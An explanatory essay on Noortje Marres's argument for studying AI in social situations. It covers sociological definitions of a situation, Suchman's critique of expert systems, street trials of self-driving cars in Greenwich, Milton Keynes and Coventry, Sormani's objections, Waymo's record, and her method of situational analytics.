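# Noortje Marres on intelligent situations and the situated study of AI

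## What sociologists mean by a situation, and their early criticism of AI

Noortje Marres, a sociologist of science and technology, argues that researchers should study artificial intelligence (AI) in the social situations where it operates, rather than as a standalone intelligent agent. In her view, the intelligence people attribute to a machine comes from a whole setting of people, props, infrastructure and routines, which changes when the machine arrives. Some of her evidence comes from trials of self-driving cars on public streets, including one in Coventry in 2017. Her argument is based on an older sociological idea of a situation and a criticism of AI from the 1980s.

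Marres is a professor in Science, Technology and Society at the University of Warwick, which she joined in 2015. The university's profile, *Noortje Marres (Professor)*, lists her training in the sociology and philosophy of science and technology, with doctoral research in Amsterdam and Paris. Her thesis, according to the Center for the Humanities' *Noortje Marres*, was on issue-centred theories of democracy. She works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make and use science and technology. Much of her earlier research was on public participation, including how people take part in environmental questions through sustainable living. She also helped to develop issue mapping, a way of tracing a public controversy through the connections between those involved. In *For a situational analytics* (2020), Marres writes that issue mapping starts with basic questions: who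 the actors are, what the issues are and where it is happening. Studying situations also involves examining how the place shapes what happens there.

### Definitions of a situation

When people say "we have a situation", they usually mean that something has gone wrong, and Marres uses the word in a similar sense. *Testing ‘AI’* (Marres and Sormani, 2023) records a conversation she had in May 2022 with Philippe Sormani, a researcher at the University of Lausanne, in which she sets out the sociological definitions she draws on.

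One definition comes from Erving Goffman, who studied everyday encounters. He held that people are in a situation when they have to ask "what is going on here?" and the possible answers multiply, with no immediate way to tell which are right. Suppose passengers on a train hear two people shouting at the far end of the carriage. It could be a quarrel or two actors rehearsing, and each passenger has to decide whether to call the guard before knowing which. Goffman thought that an observer could not settle such questions from a distance, because the people involved partly settle them through what they do. In 1964 he complained of researchers who merely correlated kinds of talk with the speakers' social attributes and neglected the situation in which the talk took place.

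The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot emphasize habit. In their definition, a situation begins when people can no longer go on in the usual way. For example, customers in a bakery queue without discussion until a man walks to the front. The customers then have to say why the order of arrival should hold, or why this man, who is unsteady on his feet, deserves an exception. Marres values the definition because it brings out how an interruption tests the routine itself.

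Andrew Barry's definition is more political. He looks for moments of friction and dispute that draw together underlying inequalities and grievances. Suppose a council proposes to remove a bus stop, and people at a public meeting start by discussing walking distances but end up asking why the same neighbourhood always loses its services. The situation includes both the dispute over the stop and the older tensions that partly emerge in it. A situation can therefore be much larger than an encounter between people in one place, and Marres relies on this when she treats the arrival of AI in society as a political situation.

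Marres argues that the definitions share *constitutive ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about what is going on that is part of social life itself and not a gap in the data. The train carriage is a slightly misleading example, since a passenger who walked down the aisle might find out that the two were actors. In the bakery, however, no amount of footage would establish whether the unsteady man may go first, because the customers decide that by letting him through or sending him back. In *For a situational analytics*, Marres writes that the definition of the situation is at stake in the situation, and that the course of events partly decides it.

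This way of thinking is much older than digital technology. Bibbert (2025), in *Assembling the Situation*, traces it to the philosopher John Dewey and to W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas, who wrote in 1928 that situations which people define as real have real consequences. For Dewey, a situation is a whole whose parts do not yet fit together, and inquiry turns it into something people can understand and act on. Journé and Raulet-Croset (2008), in *Le concept de situation*, applied Dewey and Goffman to management through two case studies, one on protecting groundwater from pollution and one on the control room of a nuclear power plant. The plant's organisation aimed for complete predictability, but its operators still met situations that it could not fully control, and they had to work out together what was happening. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but the control room is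 a hard test for the idea because few workplaces try harder to specify events in advance.

Sormani objects that Marres's definitions cover only problematic situations. He points out that an exchange of two hellos is a situation too, and so is a revolution. Goffman gave a plainer definition, which Journé and Raulet-Croset quote: any physical area in which two or more people are within sight and hearing of each other. Under this definition, two people riding a lift in silence are in a situation. Marres concedes in a footnote that Goffman was also interested in recurrent, regular forms of interaction. A researcher who follows Marres and looks for moments when people cannot go on as usual is well placed to notice what a new technology disrupts, but is likely to miss where people have absorbed it without trouble.

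### Environment, context and situation

The French sociologist Louis Quéré drew finer distinctions in a 1998 article, "The still-neglected situation?". Researchers studying people at work with computers had begun to pay attention to surroundings and objects, but Quéré thought they were lumping together things they should keep apart. Sormani illustrates the point with an example from the sociologist David Sudnow, in which a newcomer is lost in the middle of a traffic circle in Mexico City.

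The roadway, the signs and the other cars make up the newcomer's *environment*. As Quéré puts it, "Someone who is disoriented is still in an environment". An environment has no directions of its own, because people set them when they orient themselves in it. A *context* is a frame that somebody puts around the scene to make sense of it. A traffic planner might see a rush hour, and a driving instructor a lesson. The *situation* is the drive as it unfolds for the newcomer, who has to find an exit while other drivers hoot and swerve around him. It has a course in time and an outcome that nobody yet knows. On Sormani's reading of Quéré, contexts lack both. He compares the situation to a wild animal, the context to the cage and the managed environment to the zoo.

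Marres uses the terms more loosely. She often speaks of "context or situation", and she is mainly interested in what belongs to the device and what belongs to its surroundings. Adele Clarke, the sociologist whose mapping method Marres extends, rejected Quéré's category of context outright. Bibbert quotes Clarke as saying "There is no such thing as 'context'", by which she meant that anything that shapes a situation is already part of it.

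The disagreement affects how machines are studied in practice. If Quéré is right, an engineer can give a device a lot of context, such as a map, the time of day and the rules of the road, but the situation will still be more than that context. If Clarke is right, the situation is not something separate from context, and a researcher has to find out in each case which elements of the setting make a difference.

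### Lucy Suchman on plans and expert systems

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied this tradition to AI in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She criticised a model of intelligent behaviour in which a person forms a plan in the mind and then carries it out. Journé and Raulet-Croset contrast her with the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whose theory treated decisions as purely cognitive and left out action and the surroundings of the person deciding. Suchman argued instead that "the course of action depends in essential ways upon the action's circumstances" (1987 edition, quoted in Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, *AI in situated action*, 2024).

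Her evidence came from recordings of people using the help system of a complex photocopier. Suchman accepted that a person who wants a set of copies has a plan, but the plan leaves most of the work unspecified. If a single sheet comes out where the user expected a stack, she has to decide whether the machine has failed, has finished or is waiting for her to do something. She decides by looking at the tray, rereading the display and perhaps asking a colleague. The plan is one of several resources she uses, and her success depends on how well she adjusts to what she finds.

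This counted against expert systems, the programs of the time that stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Designers have to specify beforehand the conditions under which each rule applies. But if people work out what an action means from circumstances that arise as they go, no designer can list all the relevant ones, and the program will respond only to those that the designers foresaw and the machine can detect. A help system, for example, may detect that the user has lifted the lid, but not why. If she did so because she misread the previous instruction, the system will issue the next step of a procedure she is no longer following, and she may take that step as a comment on what she has just done.

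Suchman criticized a particular way of building machines and the picture of human action behind it. She did not prove that no machine could respond to its circumstances. Relieu, Salembier and Theureau, in *Introduction*, credit the study of situated action with an important renewal of ideas about action and cognition, while Mlynář and colleagues find that it has not substantially changed how engineers design and test technology. Suchman observed in 2008 that references to situated action had become "business as usual" in AI research, but she thought roboticists still treated the situation as a ready-made fact about the world. Marres and Sormani debated, among other questions, whether her criticism also applies to language models, whose developers say they learn from context.

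### Ethnomethodology and the study of AI in use

Suchman drew on ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make their activities recognisable and orderly. Harold Garfinkel developed it from the 1950s onwards. People in a queue, for example, show everyone else that it is a queue by facing the same way, keeping a certain distance and moving up when a gap opens. Garfinkel described such methods as "seen but unnoticed". Harvey Sacks and his colleagues began the closely related discipline of conversation analysis, in which researchers examine recordings of talk to see how speakers take turns, repair misunderstandings and open or close an exchange.

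Applied to AI, the approach examines what people do with a device and how they come to treat it as a driver, a tutor or someone on the other end of the phone. It leaves aside whether the device is really intelligent. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed this work in an article in *AI & Society* (online 2024, print 2025). They found 53 studies published between 1994 and 2022, only 13 of them more than ten years old. Robots appear in 27 of the studies, voice interfaces such as Alexa in 13 and animated on-screen agents in 9.

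In one study, a robot that restarted its sentence whenever it lost a person's gaze was better at getting that person's attention and so at starting an interaction. In another, a robot that met people's gaze as it greeted them received replies much more often than one that relied on a spoken greeting. A robot's ability to start a conversation therefore depends on when a passer-by looks at it and whether its movements fit that moment.

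The evidence has gaps. Researchers in this tradition prefer to record activities that would have happened without them, but only 11 of the studies did so, and 20 used an experimental setting. In 11 studies, a hidden human operator controlled the machine. Two studies dealt with automated vehicles and two with chatbots. The search ended on 21 December 2022, weeks after generative AI began to attract wide public attention. The review therefore shows an active and growing field but contains very little about the systems most people now mean by AI.

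### Model-centred accounts

Engineers and evaluators, by contrast, often start from a *model-centred account*, in which capability and risk are properties of the AI system itself and a tester can measure them apart from any one setting.

Developers have good reasons to work like this. To find out whether a new version of a system improves on the last one, they have to give both the same task under the same conditions, or the conditions may explain the difference. Other people need to be able to repeat the test. Developers also need results that carry over from one place to the next, because the same system may go into thousands of homes and offices, and nobody can watch it in each of them before its release. Where a failure could injure someone, it is better to find it before any member of the public is nearby.

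Vehicle engineers usually test a system against *scenarios*, which are fully specified descriptions of real-world events. Marres gives the examples of a child on a bicycle and a van with a birthday cake falling out of the back, and she has come across databases that hold many thousands of such descriptions. Because a scenario fixes every relevant detail, two teams can run the same event and trace a failure to its cause. Marres reports that engineers tend to take a plea for ambiguity as a lack of rigour and a sign that the speaker does not understand what systems development requires. This is a critic's account of their view, but testing does give engineers a reason to prefer determinate descriptions.

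Social scientists who use computational methods have a similar preference. *For a situational analytics* discusses a study by Voigt and colleagues, who analysed speech from police body cameras to test for racial bias in how officers address the people they stop. Marres objects that such studies favour ritualised encounters, whose features repeat from case to case, and neglect the occasions when the script breaks down. Her objection is partly fair, but some facts about social life can only be seen by setting aside the particulars of each situation. Racial bias in police speech is a pattern across many stops, and an observer at one roadside could not establish it.

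The two approaches differ on what happens to ambiguity when somebody writes a scenario. If the only uncertainty is which way the child on the bicycle will turn, engineers can write a version for each possibility and test them all. But if the people in the street are still working out among themselves what the vehicle is doing there and who should give way to whom, whoever writes the scenario has already answered those questions for them.

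## Street trials of self-driving cars and the idea of an intelligent situation

From early 2016, government-funded projects in Britain took self-driving vehicles out of the test centre and onto city streets, where the people around them were not following an engineer's scenario. The Department for Transport had explained in its 2015 code of practice that manufacturers could do much of the testing on private tracks, but that controlled tests in the real world would also be necessary because the vehicles would meet "many varied situations" in service. The lead engineer of a project in Greenwich told the *Financial Times* that driverless vehicles had to "learn how to get along with city transport".

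Since the 1980s, sociologists had complained that AI researchers ignored social life. Engineers testing self-driving cars on the street promised to include it in their tests. In *Co-existence or displacement*, Marres (2020) asks whether they did.

### British street trials, 2016 to 2018

Marres studied the GATEway project in Greenwich and the UK Autodrive project in Milton Keynes and Coventry. She read the projects' public documents. Between February 2016 and November 2018, she and her colleagues also visited the sites and attended tests, including demonstrations at a proving ground in Nuneaton.

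In every trial they observed, the organisers had changed the street to suit the vehicle. In Greenwich, a high blue fence separated the shuttle's path from the neighbouring conference centre. The organisers had improved the path's surface, marked it with a pod logo and set up cameras to monitor it, and the shuttle apparently did not run when too many people were about. In Milton Keynes, cyclists could not use the pedestrian paths where the pods ran. When Marres met a pod there in October 2018, a marshal asked her to get out of its way. She asked whether the vehicle wasn't supposed to detect pedestrians, and the marshal explained that this was a public demonstration with notable guests on board.

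Marres concludes that the trials tested technology, not society. The fences alone do not prove this, because anyone testing an unproven vehicle has good reason to keep people away, and she accepts that many of the restrictions made technical sense. A demonstration in Nuneaton, in which the test car received a signal that a fire engine was approaching, is better evidence. Marres pointed out that drivers make room for a fire engine by coordinating with each other, which is hard if nobody knows who has received the signal. After a few seconds' silence, the demonstrator said they assumed the system would be mandatory for all cars. Marres takes the answer as a sign that the designers saw getting along as an ability each vehicle has or lacks, when it is a relation between road users.

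A single exchange with a demonstrator is weak evidence. The Greenwich project also observed how pedestrians behaved around the shuttle, let people walk up and ride in it, and collected comments from the public. In Marres's view, this recorded people's attitudes but did not test how they and the vehicles might share a street.

The trials had social effects, whatever their design. Cyclists in Greenwich protested that the shuttle had taken over a riverside cycle lane, and a group called the Pedestrian Liberation Front considered a formal complaint about driverless delivery vans in Woolwich. The trials raised the question of how much street space cyclists and pedestrians would give up, although nobody had set out to study it, and this is the "displacement" in Marres's title.

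In *Put to the Test*, Marres and the sociologist David Stark (2020) argue more generally that engineers used to run tests inside a social environment but now deliberately modify the environment itself, so that they are testing "the very fabric of the social". This can be reconciled with her finding that the street trials did not test society if one distinguishes a trial's design from its effects. The Greenwich protocol measured how the shuttle performed. The fence and the new path also changed what everybody else could do there, but the protocol did not include that among the results.

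Marres wants sociologists to study these effects and to design tests of their own. In 2016 she and her colleagues borrowed a driving simulator at Warwick with a 360-degree screen that shows the driver real local roads. They collected 662 tweets about driverless cars from accounts in and around Coventry, Warwick and Birmingham, and extracted 138 issue terms, such as "job creation" and "car for the rich". They then invited social researchers, designers, engineers and policymakers to attach the issues to things in the simulator, using sticky notes and cardboard figures. One participant put a cardboard old lady in the back seat, with a note on the window that described a dashboard displaying "old lady on board" and included the word "stigma", and another fixed a basket for roadkill to the front of the car.

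Marres says the experiment demonstrated how autonomous vehicles give rise to stigmatisation. This claim is too strong, because the participants imagined the stigma and no passenger had felt it. The exercise is better evidence that a simulator can get engineers to think about people whom a trial protocol leaves out. One vehicle engineer said his profession needed help with what he called "city-ness".

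### The Coventry trial of November 2017

On 15 November 2017 the *Coventry Telegraph* published a live video on Facebook of self-driving cars in the city centre. The cars drove in and out of a car park along a stretch of road fenced off as a test track. According to the public announcement, the trial would investigate "how self-driving vehicles interact with other road users". One viewer commented that it took people every ten seconds to stop anyone crossing.

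In her conversation with Sormani, Marres uses a still from the video to ask what each thing in the scene contributed to the car's performance. She does not say separately what the cones and the labels contributed, but their functions are fairly obvious.

- The cones stood next to the car and marked off space for it.
- The fences kept the test route clear and showed passers-by that a test was going on.
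- The labels told onlookers what kind of vehicle they were looking at.
- The guard managed the traffic around the test.
- The roadside units, which are less visible, contained sensors and let vehicles communicate with each other.
- The altered road markings gave the vehicles signs that a machine could detect.

A person was also on board to react in an emergency. Marres uses the term *distribution of capacities* for how the abilities needed for a performance are shared among the device, its surroundings and the people present. She builds her argument on this idea in three steps.

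Marres first argues that the whole setting accomplishes the intelligence that people credit to the car. A fence can contribute by separating pedestrians from the car, which then hardly has to predict their reactions. A Jaguar Land Rover engineer said in a promotional video for the Coventry trial that predicting how pedestrians would react was "a massive challenge". A setting that produces a machine's apparent intelligence in this way is an *intelligent situation*, though Marres uses other terms for this idea, such as "AI situation".

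Quéré's environment had no directions of its own, but in Coventry the organisers used roadside units and markings to build directions for the machine into the street. Marres and Sormani record her conclusion that artificial intelligence here becomes "literally the accomplishment of environmental modification", and that the line between a device and its environment is getting harder to draw.

In the third step, Marres turns to the people in the street. The measures that help the machine orient itself confuse them, because they can no longer cross where they normally would or work out with a driver who goes first. She therefore objects to researchers who ask only how well an AI system copes with disruption, because they miss the disruption the system causes.

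The third step has the weakest support. An unfamiliar event confused people, as a film crew might, and the fences were temporary. To show lasting disorientation, Marres would need to compare how people used the street before and after the trial.

### Sormani's objections

Sormani agrees that the organisers of such events do a great deal to make a machine look intelligent. His own example is the 2016 match in Seoul in which AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The staff hid the program's laptop under the table, and AlphaGo's lead programmer, Aja Huang, placed its stones on the board.

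Sormani objects to starting from capacities, however. As an ethnomethodologist, he would begin with *contingencies*, the circumstances people have to deal with as an activity unfolds. He describes a passenger on a self-driving shuttle bus who was amazed at how easily it got through narrow places. At that moment the bus stopped dead for no apparent reason, and the operator remarked that it did the same thing every time. The people on board were still finding out what the bus could do, and they revised their view of it within seconds, whereas a researcher who began by dividing up capacities might credit the bus with steering and the operator with supervision. In his view, participants have to make a scene recognisable before anyone can say who or what contributed which ability to it.

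His other objection is that "a disrupted situation remains a social situation". The pedestrians in Coventry still had ways of dealing with each other, even if they were unsure about the car. They could follow the guard's directions, ask someone what was happening or film it on a phone.

Marres replies that she insists on capacities because of contingency. When people concentrate all the capacities in the machine and call it extraordinary, it comes to seem the necessary and inevitable way of doing the job. If they can see that the capacities are spread across fences, guards and sensors, they can also see that somebody arranged them this way and could arrange them differently. A council might ask, for instance, why it should give up a footpath so that a pod can find its way.

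This is a good reason for drawing up the list, but it does not answer Sormani's question about where research should begin. He grants that the two approaches are compatible, and a member of the audience thought the differences between them minimal. Sormani's second objection is more serious. It does not affect Marres's first two steps, but it means she has to show what people in the street lost and cannot infer a breakdown from a fence.

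### Evidence from developers and from Waymo

Her analysis of the cautious Coventry trial might not apply to the industry as a whole. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) provide a wider check in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*. Between 2019 and 2021 they interviewed about 50 people, including 16 who worked in research and development at self-driving technology companies and six from car companies, to find out what "autonomous" vehicles depend on. They call these dependencies *attachments*.

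One developer, speaking anonymously, denied that the cars learn at all. According to this developer, a car only records data and sends them to the "back end", where engineers use them to improve the software for the whole fleet. Most developers also gave their vehicles maps that show fixed objects to the centimetre. A former employee said that if a storm knocked a traffic light to one side, the car could stop because the street no longer matched the map. People in the industry joked that you could recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front, because most companies testing on public roads still employed safety drivers.

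Some developers saw these dependencies as problems that more data would solve. Others accepted that they would have to prepare each city separately. Still others wanted to simplify the streets, which is close to what Marres saw in Greenwich. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who moved from Nissan to Waymo, made the general point much as Marres might: "Autonomy is not an attribute intrinsic to a single entity."

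The interviews are independent of Marres's fieldwork but less independent of her outlook. Stilgoe also studies the social side of technology, and the interviewers asked directly how the vehicles relate to infrastructure and other road users. Still, the developers had little to gain by admitting that their cars needed so much help.

Driverless cars have advanced considerably since then. In early 2021 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, ran its cars within about 50 square miles of suburban Arizona. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* in *Fortune*. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

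In 2022 Marres claimed that the restrictions AI needs in order to function "render routine interaction in the street impossible". Waymo's cars count heavily against this part of her argument. They now drive in ordinary traffic, among other drivers, cyclists and people crossing the road, without the fence used in Coventry and on a scale that no cordon of fences and guards could support. More of the ability has moved into the vehicle and its software, which a reader of the Coventry analysis would not have expected.

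Her first step holds in a narrower form. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year while its city service continued. Road crews and police set up and maintain a closure as a temporary arrangement, and drivers have to recognise why patrol cars are lined up across the lanes. The state accepted the same fleet, with the same safety record, on city streets but not on freeways. This shows that a fleet-wide figure can hide a particular kind of failure, though it does not show that the cars drive badly wherever people improvise.

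The crash figures also don't measure how much help the cars get. In 2021, according to Tennant and Stilgoe, Waymo's service depended on "a large cast of behind-the-scenes support staff", and detailed maps were normal in the industry. Crash counts don't show whether Waymo has since stopped relying on such staff and maps or has extended their use to more cities. If a remote worker helps a stranded car and nobody is hurt, the ride still counts towards the safety record.

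The figures also don't show who answers for a car, and a company can greatly reduce injuries without settling that question. Marres repeats a story from Stilgoe about a police officer in San Francisco who walks around an unmanned vehicle parked in the wrong place and finds no driver to fine and no phone number to call. The University of Warwick's *Beyond the Lab*, a page about her research fellowship, describes street trials as "theatres of accountability", in which road users negotiate who has to take account of whom.

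### Situational analytics

At the end of the 2022 conversation, an audience member asked why the evidence for problems with AI was so often anecdotal. The question is a fair one to ask of the Coventry analysis, which relies on a single video. Marres answered that researchers needed ways to study AI testing as a situation "at scale". Two years earlier, she had proposed a method for this called *situational analytics*, which uses digital data to map the social, technical and media elements of a situation.

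The method extends Clarke's maps, on which a researcher records every human or nonhuman element that makes a difference in a situation. Marres adds the online platforms through which people now encounter many events. Viewers see a video of a driverless car because a platform ranks it, and perhaps because the video's maker earns money from it, so the platform helps shape what they think the situation is.

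*For a situational analytics* illustrates this with a pilot study that Marres and colleagues at the University of Siegen ran in 2017 and 2018. They wanted to know whether YouTube videos of self-driving cars let viewers judge the technology from the standpoint of everyday life in the street.

They first chose 15 videos that seemed likely to show such moments and watched them together over several days. They sorted the videos into company demonstrations, amateur test drives (mostly in Teslas) and "views from the street", in which journalists or bystanders filmed a passing test vehicle. As they watched, they wrote on sticky notes whatever seemed to matter for the car's arrival in the street, and arranged the notes into maps.

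The company films did the most to portray a social world, with cyclists and named streets, but everything in them looked scripted. The amateur drivers paid remarkably little attention to their surroundings, and one member of the group summed up their videos as "talking to self, in the fog". Notes on the views from the street mention "clumps of people on sidewalk" and a fenced-off test ground, but also "not much happens" and "people don't notice the vehicle". The last two notes fit poorly with the claim that the machines disorient people. In later work on city streets, Marres herself came to describe AI as marked more by absence than by presence, according to the University of Cambridge's *No such thing as society* (2025).

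The group then scaled up the analysis. They took six months of tweets about driverless cars, extracted the links to 4,052 YouTube videos and downloaded the makers' descriptions of them. They compiled a lexicon using their maps and the 500 most-tweeted videos. Some of its words indicated a genre, such as news, demonstration or test. Others indicated a feature, such as the road environment ("zebra crossing", "traffic light") or business ("brand", "invest"). A script then counted which features occurred with which genres. The descriptions of test videos mentioned a proportionally wider range of things in the environment than those of demonstrations did, and Marres tentatively concludes that test videos have more potential to evaluate the technology in its setting.

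The result is modest. The script analysed the videos' descriptions, not their footage, and a maker can mention a zebra crossing without showing how anybody used it. It could recognise single words but not phrases. Because the videos came from Twitter links, the platform also shaped what counted as the "situation", and Marres acknowledges that the analysis could not identify the streets where the events took place. The pilot is best read as a demonstration that researchers can extend a hand-made map to thousands of items, but lose much of the detail.

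The method can at least surprise the people who use it. In *Testing and not testing for coronavirus on Twitter*, Marres (2023) reports a study in which the team looked for moments when the difficulties of getting or giving a test became apparent. They did not expect so many messages about how the pandemic was testing relations between citizens and governments, or between individuals and their communities.

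In *Situational Analysis and Digital Methods* (2023), Carrie Friese, a sociologist at the London School of Economics who has written with Clarke on situational analysis, considers what the method might miss. She compares two funerals that she attended online during the COVID-19 pandemic. She was a passive viewer of a friend's funeral, which she watched as a livestream, alone at her desk in a bathrobe. She participated in her father's funeral in Milwaukee, where her family set up a laptop on a table so that she could receive condolences and speak about him from London.

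Friese searched YouTube and found recordings of funerals that a researcher could analyse just as Marres had analysed the test drives. She thinks such an analysis would reveal how the platform shapes mourning, which interviews with mourners cannot easily do. But nobody recorded her father's funeral, and watching strangers' funerals online is not like grieving through a screen. She worries that digital methods could erase the bodies and feelings of the people behind the screens. Her case is a thought experiment based on her own experience. She concludes that researchers should combine the two approaches.

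The pilot study of driverless cars supports her concern. When the group watched the 15 videos, they could see where people stood and whether they turned to look at the car. The script used only the descriptions written by the people who uploaded the videos, so it would miss, for example, a woman who stepped off the kerb, hesitated and went back, unless the description mentioned her.

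## The challenge to model-centred accounts of capability and risk, 2022 to 2023

Suchman had argued that the designers of expert systems could never list in advance all the circumstances that matter to people's actions. Large models trained on text and images from the internet do not need such a list, and by 2022 some researchers thought these models had learned to handle context by themselves. Marres disputed this in her 2022 conversation with Sormani, and her reply became a wider criticism of how AI researchers decide what counts as a capability or a risk.

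### Learning from context

In August 2021 the computer scientist Percy Liang introduced a Stanford University workshop on *foundation models*, large systems, such as the GPT language models, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Liang said that these models are trained on prediction tasks made from raw data, and that "Doing this at scale, results in the emergence of new capabilities". His example was in-context learning, which he described as generalization to new tasks.

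Marres reads the sociologist Harry Collins's *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) as claiming, like Liang, that training on internet data has solved AI's problem with social context. In the passage she quotes, Collins writes that social abilities would require "the full embedding of AI in language speaking social communities in society", and that AI's engagement with the internet has resolved the problem "to some extent". Her reading is too strong, because Collins concedes only a partial solution, and his book's subtitle is *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*.

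Marres objects that both men are very selective about context. They seem to define it as whether an utterance or interaction has occurred before in text or images, which leaves out bodies, materials and co-presence (people being physically present to each other). In the bakery queue, for example, a model trained on thousands of stories about queues could suggest what the customers might say to the unsteady man. But what the customers do also depends on how unsteady he looks and whether the woman at the front steps aside. The definition also leaves out situations that AI creates, such as one Marres mentions in which an Uber delivery robot drove into a crime scene.

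Marres's account of context fits the training of a model better than it fits in-context learning, but she doesn't distinguish between the two. With in-context learning, a user might show a model three complaints sorted by urgency and ask it to sort a fourth, and the model does so without retraining. The context is the material given to the model, and the fourth complaint may be unlike anything in its training data. Her point still holds in a narrower form, because a model can only use what somebody has typed in or what it can collect through its tools. Current models can search the web and operate a computer, so they miss less than the models of 2022 did.

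### Duplex and Tay

In May 2018 Google's chief executive presented a supposedly live telephone call on stage, in which Duplex, an automated assistant, spoke to a hairdresser and apparently passed for a human. Two years earlier, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users from the message board 4chan taught it to post racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

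Marres points out that people call Google's event a demonstration of AI's capabilities and Microsoft's a demonstration of the ethical dangers of applying it. She thinks people should treat the two alike. In each case the machine's behaviour arose from interaction with people, in a setting that a company had arranged. Google scripted its demonstration, while Microsoft let anyone take part, and Marres adds that the users' behaviour was not unexpected. If researchers can learn something about neural networks from a polite call, they can also learn something from what she calls the "perverse socialization" of Tay.

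The classification matters because it determines who has to respond. If Tay's racism is a problem of ethics, the developers can keep their idea of contextual learning and leave the failure to somebody else. Marres wants the field to accept that both situations are part of AI, so that it cannot "cherry-pick" the contexts that suit development, though she does not want every computer scientist to study conversations with chatbots. Sormani is less interested in settling what belongs to AI. *Enabling 'AI'?* (Jaton and Sormani, 2023), the introduction to a special issue, sets aside the question of whether AI exists at all.

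Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a related argument that the first question in AI policy should be whether a product works, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. People often treat this question as secondary to ethics. Raji's group also thinks that claims about function are often easier to measure, although the people concerned have different expectations. Marres and Raji's group agree that a failure can be evidence about the technology itself, but Raji's group has more confidence in measurement.

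### Scenarios and the road

Marres interviewed 12 British experts on connected and automated vehicles in 2022 and 2023. When she asked one engineer about the complexity of the situations that vehicles encounter, he answered that engineers had long ago learned to identify fixed things such as crossings and traffic lights. The real challenge, he said, was to model other "agents", who are not always rational and do not all behave alike. These agents follow the rules of the road, he said, but their behaviour also has statistical properties, which children learn by watching how vehicles move: "what we are implicitly learning is physics".

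The engineer took other road users seriously, but in Marres's view he located the whole problem in the statistical models inside individual brains and left out what road users settle between them. Suppose two cars meet where parked vans leave room for only one, and one driver flashes her headlights. The flash could mean "come through" or "I'm coming". It becomes an invitation when the other driver sets off and she waits.

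An engineer could reply that a model can include how each driver responds to the other. The interview doesn't rule this out, and Waymo's cars must already manage many such encounters.

Marres has a better argument about turning a street into scenarios. A scenario fixes every relevant aspect of an event, but somebody has to decide which aspects are relevant. Carolin Gerlitz, who chaired the conversation, gave an example from research on Waymo's public datasets. The labels covered pedestrians, cyclists and cars. When her group ran images through Google's image-recognition software as a workaround, they got quite different categories, such as people facing each other. A test based on the first set of labels might include two pedestrians on a kerb without recording that they are deep in conversation and unlikely to cross.

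Better labels could fix that omission. Marres is more concerned about questions that no label covers, such as whether people want these machines in their streets and what political process could legitimately decide this. She considers a division of labour in which engineers develop scenarios while sociologists study ambiguity, but rejects it as a full solution because it would separate the technical dispute from the political one. She gives the example of the "digital road", a tightly managed space with no bicycles and no variations in speed. A vehicle could do very well there because the situations that would be difficult for it can no longer arise.

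Scenarios can still be a reasonable way to test brakes or sensors. A council could let residents vote on a trial and also require the vehicle to pass every scenario first. Marres's criticism applies when officials treat the test results as settling the political question too.

### Who counts as affected

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation considers a system's social effects and consults the people concerned. Marres calls these assessments an important step in the right direction. But they usually begin by identifying the affected community and the stakeholders, which assumes that developers can always do this from their own position. She thinks people often turn out to be relevant in ways that nobody in the design process could have recognised. Learning systems also keep changing, so a list that was correct at the start may become outdated.

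Her example is the citizen journalists of Coventry, who publicised the 2017 trial and the confusion around it. Jaguar Land Rover, the local car company, did not recognise them as a relevant group, although they affected what the public learned about the trial. The example is a little awkward. The video she uses came from the *Coventry Telegraph*'s Facebook page, though she describes the person filming as an accidental passer-by. People who publicise a trial also have a different claim to be consulted from people it may harm. The Greenwich cyclists who complained about losing a riverside lane would have been a clearer case of harm, but a competent assessor could have foreseen their complaint.

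An assessment should stay open after a system goes into use, so that people not on the original list can add themselves. This would not help anyone seriously injured in the first week, so assessors would still need to make their best guess beforehand.

### How far the context extends

Gerlitz asked where the relevant context ends. Her research centre had studied activities distributed across people and media for almost eight years and still found it very hard to draw a boundary. Marres admitted that social researchers also have to select, but said they should draw attention to many kinds of situations, including some whose relevance is not immediately clear. She added that computer scientists should not decide alone what is part of AI and what is merely an application of it.

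That answer about who should draw the boundary is reasonable, but it leaves a tester unsure when to stop adding features of the setting. One workable rule would be to include a feature if changing it changes the result. A tester could, for instance, run the same delivery robot with and without a police officer nearby. The rule would miss features that nobody thought to vary, but Marres's open-ended fieldwork could help find them.

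Marcus Burkhardt, who had asked from the audience about anecdotal evidence, also wondered whether something in the technology itself might cause the problems. Marres called for methods that work at scale and complained that policy debates show little interest in how accountability problems arise in situations. Sormani referred to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who saw the attention to striking accidents as a sign that citizens have few chances to take part in decisions about technology.

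Both replies help explain why anecdotes are so common, but neither makes them better evidence of how often things go wrong. A single case can refute the claim that a system never does something, but showing whether the failure is rare also requires counting the cases in which nothing went wrong.

Sormani's complaint that Marres considers only problematic situations matters here too, because most encounters with a capable system are uneventful. Gerlitz wondered whether Marres's definition of a situation blended into that of a crisis. In reply, Marres gave the example of telephone bots that trap callers in loops. She said that moments like these, when people cannot go on as usual, are so common that the difficulty is connecting them to a crisis the public would recognise. She also defended her emphasis on interaction because it draws attention to people in different positions who somehow have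 to coordinate. But people also coordinate in successful encounters, so if the Duplex call and Tay both belong to the study of AI, so do routine calls in which a machine books a haircut and nobody objects.

### What belongs to the model

Developments since 2022 have strengthened the case for the model-centred account. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so the proof's validity does not depend on where it is checked or who is watching.

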